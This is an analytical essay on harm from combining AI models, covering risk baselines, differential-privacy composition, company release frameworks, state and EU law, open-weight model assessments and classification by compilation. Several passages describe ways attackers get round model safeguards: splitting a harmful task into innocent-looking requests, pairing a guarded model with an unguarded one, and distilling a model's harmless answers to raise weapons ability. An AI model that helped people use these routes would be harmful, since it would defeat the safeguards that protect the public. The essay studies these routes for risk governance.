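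In January, *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a broad consensus on judging the risks of openness by marginal risk. People increasingly disagreed about which baseline to use. Williams and colleagues list four in use or under discussion: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, reduces the choice to a "pre-AI" baseline, which leaves out modern AI systems (for example, by assuming only the technology of 2023), and a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers were inconsistent about which one they meant.

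Competitors' models are the most contentious baseline, because several companies' policies allow them to relax safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that the danger already exists, so relaxing safeguards adds little. According to Williams and colleagues, this holds only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain no extra benefit from using the two models together. They think the last condition is unlikely to be met, citing the experiments by Jones and colleagues. In the example, B's developer might see that A already poses a risk of 1, decide that another model with a risk of 1 makes no difference, and drop B's safeguards, which would raise the total risk from 1 to 10.

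Work from 2026 suggests that this disagreement remains unresolved. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI with industries that set limits on absolute risk. In United States aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. That limit applies to an aircraft maker even if a competitor's planes are less safe. The paper lists as an unsolved problem how to measure AI risk so that companies can be compared and risk building up across all of them can be detected. In November, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations of open-weight models still didn't compare them systematically with any baseline. They recommend specifying in advance which changes should lead to new tests.

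### Small steps and a rising baseline

When developers measure each release against whatever is already available, every risky release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose A is out and B would add 9, which is over the limit. B's developer instead releases three versions over a year, each adding 3. Every version passes, and the total goes from 1 to 4, then 7, then 10, the same as if the regulator had approved B at the start. Gradual improvement by several companies would have the same effect, even if none of them were trying to evade the limit. This method also puts no cap on the total, so ten further releases that each add 4 would bring it to 50.

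The increase can be faster than that. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. This would happen if people judged each increase in proportion to the current level. If each release is allowed to be 20% riskier than the last, the total risk could reach about 6 times its starting level after ten releases and 38 times after twenty. The paper's strongest objection is to comparing a new open-weight model with previous ones, because no one can withdraw open-weight models if the total risk turns out to be too high.

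An alternative is to keep the baseline fixed, for example at the world before either model. The first version of B would then pass with a total of 4, and the second would fail with 7. But early releases would use up the allowance, so risks that others created could block later developers. Once the total is over the limit, even a harmless release fails. For example, C, the near-copy of B, would add nothing after A and B were out, but it would fail because the total would still be 10. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) leaves the choice between fixed and moving baselines open. It says that fixed standards are clear and consistent but could hold back careful developers while others carry on with weaker safeguards, whereas a moving baseline can allow "risk creep".

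A regulator could reasonably ask for both the marginal risk, which shows what one decision changes, and the total risk, which shows whether all the decisions so far are acceptable. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* takes a step towards this by recommending that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. It's less clear who would reduce it, since no single developer controls the total.

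A low marginal risk can even be a sign that the total risk is very high. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs*, one reader suggested that since there are between three and ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply disputed this, using the case of three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The arithmetic supports the reply. The probability of at least one disaster is 80% with one developer, 96% with two, and 99.2% with three. The third developer adds only 3.2 percentage points, about one thirty-first of the total, and so looks fairly safe by comparison. The interaction between any two of these developers is negative, the opposite of the interaction between A and B, because a second disaster adds nothing to the probability of having at least one.

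### Too many combinations to test

Even with an agreed baseline, evaluators would still have to find the dangerous combinations. The example has only one pair to check. If 50 models are already available, a new one forms 50 pairs, 1,225 triples (50 × 49 / 2) and 19,600 sets of four with them. At one day per test, the pairs would take 50 days and the triples more than three years, during which developers would release many more models. These figures count each set of models once, but people can also use the same models in a different order, divide the work differently, or merge open-weight models in different proportions.

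Testers can reduce the number of combinations by grouping similar models. In the threat model of Jones and colleagues, an attacker benefits from combining models only when they have different strengths. If the 50 existing models fell into five groups with similar strengths, a tester could take one model from each group and check 10 pairs and 10 triples. This works only if the tester knows which strengths matter. Otherwise, a model with an unusual specialty might be grouped with models that lack it and never be tested.

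Another approach is to give skilled testers all the models at once and let them look for dangerous combinations, as an attacker would. Any harm they find is real, so the result is a lower bound on R. If they find nothing, they may have missed a dangerous combination. Deciding that the total risk is acceptable requires an upper bound that also holds for combinations nobody has tried.

### Differential privacy, where releases do have a ceiling

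Statisticians have solved a version of this problem for personal data. Suppose a hospital announces that 40 of its patients have an illness, then admits one more patient and announces that the number is 41. Neither figure alone identifies anyone, but a person who knows who was admitted can compare the two and learn that patient's diagnosis. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) recounts that data holders once relied on removing names and other identifying details, which failed because people could combine data from different places. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork set out in 2006, limits what anyone can learn from such combinations by adding a controlled amount of random noise to the published results.

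The definition compares two versions of the data, D and D′, which are identical except for one person's record. M is the random procedure that produces the published result. M is ε-differentially private if, for every possible set of results O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O]

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. If ε is 0.1, one person's record can make any published result at most about 10.5% more likely, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. Anyone who sees the result can learn very little about that person. To publish a count with this much protection, the standard method adds noise that changes it by about 10 on average. That noise would hide the difference between 40 and 41 but leave a count of 100,000 patients almost as useful as before.

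Under the composition rule, if one release has a privacy loss of ε₁ and another has ε₂, each with its own fresh noise, the two together have a loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. The losses add because the probability factors multiply: e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂). Ten releases at 0.1 each therefore have a total loss of at most 1, so one person's record can make any combination of the ten results at most about 2.7 times as likely. A hospital can set a privacy budget of 1, subtract 0.1 for each release, and stop after the tenth, without testing any pairs or triples.

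This rule has no interaction term because the ε of a statistical release limits how much the release can reveal about a person when combined with any other information, including information that someone publishes later. Model A's test score of 1 describes only A.

An equivalent number for an AI model would have to be at least as large as its marginal risk when added to every possible set of other models. A adds 1 by itself and 9 when added to B, so its number would be 9, and so would B's. These add up to 18, a valid but loose ceiling on the true joint risk of 10. But under the limit of 5, neither model could be released, even though either would be fairly safe without the other.

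### What AI releases lack

Data holders can prove a limit on the privacy loss from a release because they choose how much noise to add. AI developers have to discover their models' dangerous abilities by testing, which can miss some. A worst-case number for a model's joint risk would also have to cover every model it could be combined with, including future ones. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that almost any capable model can contribute to some harm, that number might be high for nearly every useful model.

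A privacy budget also needs someone who can add up the losses and stop further releases. In the hospital example, one institution holds the data, records every release and can refuse the eleventh. No one has that role for AI models, so if ten developers each kept to a budget of 1, the total could still reach 10. Differential privacy has the same weakness when several institutions hold data about one person. If two hospitals each use a budget of 1 on the same patient, the composition rule still bounds the combined loss, but at 2 instead of 1.

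Two other differences are harder to address. First, privacy loss has one unit and concerns one clearly defined thing, a person's record, whereas AI models can contribute to many kinds of harm that are hard to put on a common scale. Second, noise can hide an individual while leaving the facts about a large group nearly intact, but an AI model's useful and dangerous abilities are often the same ability, such as finding flaws in software, so there is no obvious way to weaken one and keep the other.

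### Limiting what one model gives away

The provider of a hosted model is closest to the hospital's position, because it controls all of that model's answers. Glukhov and colleagues asked whether such a provider could limit what someone learns from many answers that are each acceptable. Most safety tests check whether a single answer is forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues instead measure how much the answers help someone work out the reply to a forbidden question. If a person gives the correct reply a probability of p before seeing the answers and q afterwards, the leakage is

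q × log(q / p)

For example, if the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is about 1.98, using natural logarithms. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02 because the person still has almost no idea which reply is right. Like marginal risk, this measure accounts for what the person already knew.

Suppose the provider can guarantee that no single answer has an expected leakage above ε. Glukhov and colleagues proved that the expected leakage from k answers in separate conversations is at most

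kε + a term for how the answers depend on one another

The extra term is zero if, for instance, the answers are independent of one another once the fact in question is fixed. The leakages then add, as in differential privacy, so ten answers with a leakage of 0.1 each have a total leakage of at most 1.

The extra term can also make up the whole leak. For example, someone might want to learn a secret digit, which is 7. One answer gives a random digit, 5. Another gives the last digit of the sum of the secret and the random digit, which is 2, because 7 + 5 = 12. Each answer alone leaks nothing, because it is equally likely whatever the secret is. But someone with both can work out the secret, because 7 is the only digit that gives a last digit of 2 when added to 5. Since each answer's leakage is zero, kε is zero too, and the whole leak comes from the term for dependence. That term plays much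 the same role as the interaction term of 8 does for models A and B.

Limiting each answer is therefore not enough unless the provider also knows how the answers fit together, which is difficult to determine when the requests arrive in separate conversations or from different accounts.

Even where the limit holds, it makes the model less useful. Glukhov and colleagues proved that an honest user can learn at most ε from an answer, plus an amount that depends on how separate the user's question is from the forbidden ones. A user asking about medieval farming need not lose much, but a vaccine researcher whose question has nearly the same answer as a forbidden one can learn little more than ε. Relaxing the limit to help the researcher would also allow more leakage to an attacker who asks the same thing. Glukhov and colleagues discuss enforcing a limit by having the model sometimes give random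 replies, which would mislead honest users too.

The trade-off follows from the overlap between useful and harmful knowledge, so it holds however good the provider's filters are. This result depends on measuring usefulness by how much a user learns, though. Someone who only wants a model to tidy up a letter may learn nothing from it and still find it useful.

The guarantee also assumes that attackers' starting knowledge falls within a particular range, so the problem of choosing a baseline returns. A new open-weight model can give attackers knowledge they didn't have when the provider set its limit, and the provider would then have to check whether the limit still holds. If attackers also query another company's hosted model, the two providers would need to know how their answers combine, but neither has the other's records.

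## Do present release rules count combined harm?

In late 2026, the rules on releasing AI models mostly leave out combined harm, although few exclude it outright. These rules are safety frameworks that companies wrote for themselves and a few laws in the European Union, California and New York. The two kinds overlap, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in all three places.

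A release rule can fail to account for combined harm on any of four points: what the developer judges, which baseline it uses, whether testers include other models and tools, and whether another company's release can prompt the developer to reassess.

### What the companies judge

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8, 2026 requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's released models and some that it uses only internally, so a report could in principle consider what two Claude models can do together. But Anthropic gathers evidence on each model separately and uses other companies' models mainly for comparison. It also expects to analyse similar models as a group, which avoids repetition but wouldn't reveal much about combinations, since attackers gain most from combining models with different strengths.

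Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it argued that what matters to society is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Its argument was about competition, although the phrase could also describe combined harm. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

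OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI applies it to every frontier model it plans to release, to agents that are substantially more capable than earlier ones, and to significant changes in how it offers an existing model, such as publishing the weights. In each field, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could create a new route to such harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

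OpenAI does consider other companies' models at one point in this process, when its advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The group takes into account any outside models that have crossed the same thresholds and what is publicly known about their safeguards. But a model can be dangerous in combination with another without having crossed any threshold. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the weaker model was useful to the attacker because it complied with requests, even though it was often bad at the task.

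Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise sets its thresholds, called critical capability levels, for individual models. In Meta's framework of February 2025, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. That test gives no clear result when an attacker needs two models, because removing either one would stop the attack, but neither enables it alone.

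### Baselines from 2021 and 2023

Anthropic and OpenAI both measure some dangerous abilities against the technology of an earlier year. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds for new chemical and biological weapons if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline.

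An old, fixed baseline prevents the "risk creep" described in the previous section, because a company can't justify releasing a new model by comparing it to one that a competitor released last month.

However, a fixed baseline can also hide combined harm. Suppose testers give one group the tools of 2021 and another group those tools plus the new model. Neither group has the other models of 2026, but a real attacker does. In the earlier example, testing model B without model A would give a risk of 1, even though releasing B adds 9.

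The difficulty is that the same list of tools sets the standard of comparison and determines what the people with the new model can combine it with. Testers could separate these by using three groups: one with the tools of 2021, one with everything available today except the new model, and one with everything including the new model. Comparing the first and third groups would show the total increase in risk since 2021, and comparing the second and third would show how much this release added. Neither company's framework requires such a test.

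### How tools enter the tests

OpenAI tries to measure the most an attacker could get out of a model. It tests a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolds, meaning software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, it also trains the model further to see what an attacker could turn it into. One of its biology tests checks whether the model can work directly with tools, for instance by ordering materials online.

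OpenAI's kind of test, which is run without refusals, catches some combined harm. If a model could do a whole harmful task without its refusals, the test would reveal that ability even with no second model present. The test doesn't show whether the model's safeguards hold when an attacker asks only for innocent-looking parts of the task. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered nearly half of such partial requests. A developer that tests its safeguards only with jailbreaks would therefore miss an important way around them.

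The test is much less useful when the combined models and tools have different abilities. A general model that can't design a protein still can't when it stops refusing, and testers will learn what it can do with a protein design program only if they give it that program.

OpenAI's thresholds mention tools at the Critical level. A model can reach this level in cybersecurity if, when "tool-augmented", it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced the first model to meet this threshold and described what Astra could do "with the right tools and access". OpenAI had already begun treating tools as part of the danger. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company decided on August 7 that Astra might have reached this level, and then required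 monitoring of all use of the model with tools, including outside training and testing. It estimated that its monitoring took about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

OpenAI sometimes judges a model and its tools as a unit. The wording neither forbids nor requires testers to count another company's model as one of those tools. The cybersecurity threshold also concerns what a system does without human guidance, so it fits an agent better than an attacker who copies answers from one model into another.

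One of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry could cover combined harm. For models that can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights. This is a claim about what happens in the world, so a complete argument would have to account for people who also use other models. Anthropic expects to keep meeting this standard but doesn't guarantee it, and the policy doesn't require it to test Claude alongside other developers' models.

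Anthropic's first policy included a commitment that applied more directly to combinations of models: protection against distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped this commitment for models under its lower tier of safeguards, reasoning that they had not reached potentially harmful thresholds. Anthropic was judging the source model alone. But Kaunismaa and colleagues later used harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the same year, to make an open-weight model better at chemical weapons tasks.

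### What reopens a judgment

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies commonly set out when companies will test their models during training, before release and after release. Companies usually run a new test because their own model has changed.

Anthropic has a better chance of noticing a new danger from outside when it prepares its regular reports than between them. Each report covers every model still on offer, so if another company released a tool in spring that made Claude more dangerous, Anthropic could account for that in the summer report. Between reports, Anthropic commits to publishing a new analysis only when one of its own models is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed or, for some internal models, significantly riskier.

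OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its published risk assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". The framework's examples are further training, new uses of the model within OpenAI's own systems, and a serious incident. They don't include another developer's release, which could undermine the basis just as badly.

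OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the assessments of its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed. This is the wrong test for combined harm, because the release of model B can change what people can do with model A even if model A stays the same. Two other provisions are more promising. OpenAI may run lighter tests whenever it has reason to believe that a model's risk has changed. When it accepts a risk, it also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning might no longer hold. It could use that record to name the kinds of outside tools that should lead to a new assessment.

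### When a rival has released a similar model

OpenAI's framework has a clause for the case where another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. When it appeared, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is more specific than that. It lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires, once it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did, and only on three conditions:

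- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support this claim.

The condition on overall risk could cover combined harm if OpenAI asks what people could do with both models together. But OpenAI could also just compare the models and conclude that a second, similar one changes little. Having better safeguards than the rival model doesn't rule out combined harm, since pairing a well-protected model with a poorly protected one worked in many of the experiments.

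Anthropic has no equivalent clause, but its promises also depend on competitors. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them. In other cases, it says it would strongly consider pausing but doesn't commit to doing so. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter called the move from unconditional to conditional commitments "massive" and argued that the earlier policy had clearly presented itself as unconditional.

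The policy also sets rules for decisions justified by marginal risk. If Anthropic finds that the industry is creating a high level of risk and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic will also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total.

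These are useful checks on a convenient argument. But Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower, given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. Under this definition, other companies' models can only reduce the estimate of Anthropic's risk. When harm comes from combining models, they should increase it, because they supply what Anthropic's model lacks.

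In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind likewise wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Most of the detail is in the safety and security chapter of a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply.

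These rules come closest to recognising combined harm. The Act's introductory recitals, which help to interpret the law but don't impose duties, mention a model's access to tools as a factor in its risk. The Code goes further and lists possible sources of systemic risk that include access to tools (including other AI models) and interactions with other AI models and systems. A developer that signs the Code therefore has a reason to consider at least some combinations.

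Developers still have a lot of discretion under the Code. It doesn't name the outside models they should test with, and it lets them define their own levels of acceptable risk. For example, OpenAI's published account of how it follows the Code lists market analyses, outside research and "insights from other deployed models" among its sources of evidence, and OpenAI's highest risk levels include models connected to tools. But the account doesn't commit OpenAI to testing its models together with anyone else's.

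### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) deals with combinations directly. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on the risks of new models. The law covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

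The law excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. If the model did materially contribute, the harm still counts, even if the attacker also needed other software. The exclusion removes very little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. Its main effect is probably to reassure developers that they aren't responsible just because someone used their model at some point in an attack.

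SB 53 also excludes information that people can find in a similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is a foundation model (the law's term for a type of general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's chatbot. Because the baseline for this exclusion leaves out foundation models, it avoids the problem of a rising baseline.

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 differed from California's law. That version covered harm that a developer's model "caused or materially enabled" if it reached 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented the harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the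 act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, so California's wording is probably the better guide for both states.

### What "materially" might mean

SB 53 doesn't define a material contribution, and OpenAI repeats the phrase in its framework without defining it. The phrase has at least three plausible readings, which can lead to opposite results.

One reading is to ask whether the harm would have happened without the model. In the flawed-code experiment by Jones and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus clearly made a material difference to Llama 2 70B, but the small gain it gave Mixtral is harder to call material. This reading also fails when an attacker could have used either of two similar models. Each developer could then say, like the mine operators in the asbestos example, that the other's model would have done just as well.

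A court could instead ask whether the model was a substantial factor in the harm, as courts often do in negligence cases. A contribution can be substantial even if something else could have replaced it, so neither developer could avoid liability by blaming the other. But someone would have to decide how much help counts as substantial.

The narrowest reading would count only help that is specific to the harm, such as detailed instructions for spreading a pathogen, and not the answer to an ordinary chemistry question. This would protect developers from responsibility for almost everything their models do, which is a reasonable aim, but it would also exclude the most typical combined harm, in which the frontier model gives only innocent-looking answers. The list of covered conduct may exclude these answers too, since it's doubtful that answering an ordinary question counts as expert-level assistance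 in creating a weapon.

The law also requires the risk to be foreseeable. A developer can foresee that people will use its model with popular existing biological tools, and perhaps with better versions of them. It is much less clear that a developer can foresee a kind of tool nobody has built yet.

### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

The two assessments below show how developers have applied such standards to open-weight models, where a mistake is hardest to correct. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model by modifying it. Its researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* calls this method malicious fine-tuning.

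For biology, OpenAI's researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and let gpt-oss browse the web during training. For cybersecurity, they trained it in a coding environment on capture-the-flag challenges, where the goal is to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. The modified gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which was itself below the High threshold in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

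OpenAI's test was stricter than most because it didn't rely on refusals that an attacker could remove. OpenAI removed them itself first, so it could estimate the risk before an irreversible release. The test also covered one tool, a browser.

The comparison with o3 shows that the modified model was weaker than a hosted model OpenAI already considered acceptable, but it doesn't measure combined harm. An attacker can use both models, and a private copy of gpt-oss lacks o3's safeguards and monitoring. Whether gpt-oss added much to o3 depends on what the two could do together. A worst-case test could also have included training gpt-oss on harmless answers from a stronger hosted model, the method that Kaunismaa and colleagues tested on other open-weight models.

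OpenAI's conclusion may well have been right, because an attacker could already pair o3 with another open-weight model that would comply with harmful requests. But that argument depends on gpt-oss having no unusual strengths, and OpenAI's finding that it might slightly increase biological capabilities is a reason to check whether that's true.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

A year later, Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that a safe release depends on whether the model is safe, including after someone removes its safeguards, and whether the ecosystem around it is ready.

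The company uses "readiness" to mean layers of defence, in which organisations can fix their software early and detect attacks in progress, and researchers are developing ways to use AI for defence. Defenders need access to capable models to prepare, but wider access also helps attackers. Thinking Machines Lab suggests widening access in stages, for example by first offering a monitored interface, then letting customers train a model that stays on the company's computers, and giving vetted defenders access. At each stage, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

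The company assessed the Inkling models themselves more narrowly. Because neither was among the most capable models, it mainly asked whether publishing their weights would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. It also considered whether the models' ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising and using them, could make harmful abilities more accessible.

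Thinking Machines Lab ran three sets of its own tests on both models. The first covered weapons and hacking, including what the models knew and whether they could use it in realistic settings. The second covered general misuse, including tasks in which the models acted as agents with tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. The company found that both models performed in line with other open-weight models on all three.

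Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested weapons and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might deceive people or resist control. The company trained the models further to find their worst-case abilities. It concluded from all this that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

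Asking about the ecosystem is better than judging the model alone, since the harm a model can do depends partly on what surrounds it. But the company describes the ecosystem mainly in terms of defenders. A full answer to the second question would also cover the models and tools that an attacker could use with Inkling. Comparing Inkling with other open-weight models isn't enough, because if those models are all weak at design and Inkling is no better, it can pass the comparison and still be useful for operating a specialised design program.

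Thinking Machines Lab points out that a model held back today may become less risky as the ecosystem changes, and so might be released later. A model can also become riskier after its weights are public, if another company releases a model that is dangerous in combination with it. Staged release helps only if that second model appears before the last stage.

### Reasons for judging models one at a time

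Developers have good reasons to focus on their own models. They control these models and have full access to them, but know much less about competitors' models. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply. Judging models one at a time also makes it clear who is responsible. If approval of a developer's model depended on every other model, the developer could blame a bad outcome on someone else's release.

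Time is another constraint. OpenAI writes that it now releases models more often and therefore needs automated tests that can keep up. It couldn't test each one with every other model and tool available. Some harms also depend so much on how people use a model that testing before release is of little use. OpenAI takes this view of political manipulation and thinks monitoring after release deals with many of those risks better.

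For these reasons, developers can't test every combination, but they could still test a few likely partners, such as a leading open-weight model without refusals and the most widely used biological tools. Wang and colleagues tested 15 frontier models with six biological tools, so the work is feasible for companies that already run much larger evaluations. These companies also study their competitors' models to judge whether a rival's release would justify weaker safeguards, and they could use the same knowledge to find combinations that call for stronger ones.

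The first four rows of the table describe the main standing rules, and the last two describe the assessments, each a single decision under a company's own standards.

| Rule or assessment | What is judged | Baseline | Other models and tools | What reopens the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All its released models, with evidence for each | Best AI models of 2023, for new weapons | No duty to test with other developers' models | Regular reports; a significantly more capable model of its own |
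| OpenAI | Each frontier model or major change | Tools of 2021, for known biological threats | Tools included; other developers' models not mentioned as partners | Mainly changes to its own models, or a serious incident |
| EU Code of Practice | Each model with systemic risk | Largely left to the developer | Listed as possible sources of risk | Grounds to doubt that the risk is still acceptable |
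| California's SB 53 | A developer's frontier models | Public information from sources other than foundation models | Harm counts if the model materially contributes | New or substantially modified models |
| gpt-oss | The model after harmful training | OpenAI o3 and existing open-weight models | Web browsing and a coding environment | Weights can't be recalled |
| Inkling | The model and the readiness of defences | Existing open-weight models | Tests with tools; other models used for comparison | Weights can't be recalled |

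## How do classification authorities decide when harmless items must be secret together?

United States officials may classify a collection of harmless items only if the items together reveal something new that would qualify as secret. This rule is in section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009), the presidential order that governs most official secrecy. Unlike most rules for releasing AI models, it directly addresses harm from combinations. But officials have disagreed for decades about when to use such a rule, and some think they should rarely need it.

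### The two conditions

Under the order, a classification authority may classify information only if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security and the authority can identify or describe that damage. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as military plans or intelligence sources. The lowest level, Confidential, is for information whose disclosure could be expected to cause damage. Secret is for serious damage and Top Secret is for exceptionally grave damage.

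Under Section 1.7(e), officials may classify a compilation if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items don't reveal.

Suppose a navy laboratory's travel records show that its expert on submarine batteries visits a small town every month. A separate notice shows that a factory in that town has won a navy contract, without giving the purpose. Someone who has both records can guess that the factory makes submarine batteries. If revealing this link could damage national security, an official could classify a file containing both records while leaving each one unclassified on its own.

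A file that fails either condition stays unclassified. If the two records together show only that the expert and the factory's owner use the same hotel, the relationship is new but harmless. If the contract notice already mentions submarine batteries, the file reveals nothing new, and the official should consider classifying the notice instead.

The order also limits secrecy. Officials who have significant doubt about the need to classify something must leave it unclassified, and they may not use secrecy to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. They can reclassify information that was properly declassified and released only if the head of the agency personally approves and the agency can recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5200.01-V1* (2012), a manual on information security, recovery means that the department can contact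 most of the people who have the information and retrieve every form of it. If both battery records were already on public websites, officials could probably do very little.

### Current practice in the Department of Defense

The order appears to still be in force in late 2026. The Department of Justice notes in its FOIA guide that the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both kept it. In January 2025 the Department of Defense issued *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide*, whose instructions are written under the order and also allow for a successor. In August 2025 the Department of the Air Force (2025) renewed its own guidance under the older manual.

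Most people who mark documents as secret are derivative classifiers, who apply decisions that a classification authority has already made, usually by looking them up in a security classification guide. A guide lists which facts about a programme are secret, at what level and for how long. The 2025 instructions therefore require the authority to decide in advance which combinations are secret and to describe them clearly in the guide. The authority should also find out whether another authority has already classified the same combination, and must review the guide at least every five years.

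According to the Department of Defense, information qualifies for classification by compilation when "the whole is greater than the sum of the parts". The department gives authorities a long list of questions to consider, including whether links between a programme's information and public facts cause problems, and whether classifying the information would protect it effectively, and for how long. Authorities should also ask whether a capability is "susceptible to data aggregation from artificial intelligence". This is sensible because software may quickly find a combination that nobody would have had time to assemble by hand.

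The department also bars public release of the guides themselves, even unclassified ones, because a guide's contents taken together may point to critical information. Staff may mark an unclassified guide as controlled unclassified information, a category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

A short extract from a secret compilation can be hard to classify, since it may contain only harmless items. A derivative classifier who copies part of the compilation has to read the explanation on the original document and, if that isn't clear enough, ask whoever wrote it.

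### Checking a decision

The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, has used a checklist called *Methodology for Determining Appropriateness of an Original Classification Decision*. An archived copy from 2008 was written for the previous order, which had the same rule on compilations. It tells reviewers to ask three questions about a compilation:

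- Does it reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification?
- Did a classification authority make that decision, following the rest of the checklist?
- Is it true that the individual items don't otherwise reveal the association or relationship?

According to the end of the checklist, reviewers can settle everything with a simple document review and, if necessary, some questions to the classifiers. That seems optimistic for compilations, because a reviewer can see whether one item in the file reveals the secret, but would have to look beyond the file to find out whether the same connection is already public.

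In each of a dozen instructions issued in July 2008, the Chief of Naval Operations told officials to consider classification by compilation when updating the Navy's classification guides, because the Navy's networks and websites held so much data. The Federation of American Scientists, which reported the change, called classification by compilation a disputed area of policy that is open to misuse, since it requires even more subjective judgment than ordinary classification.

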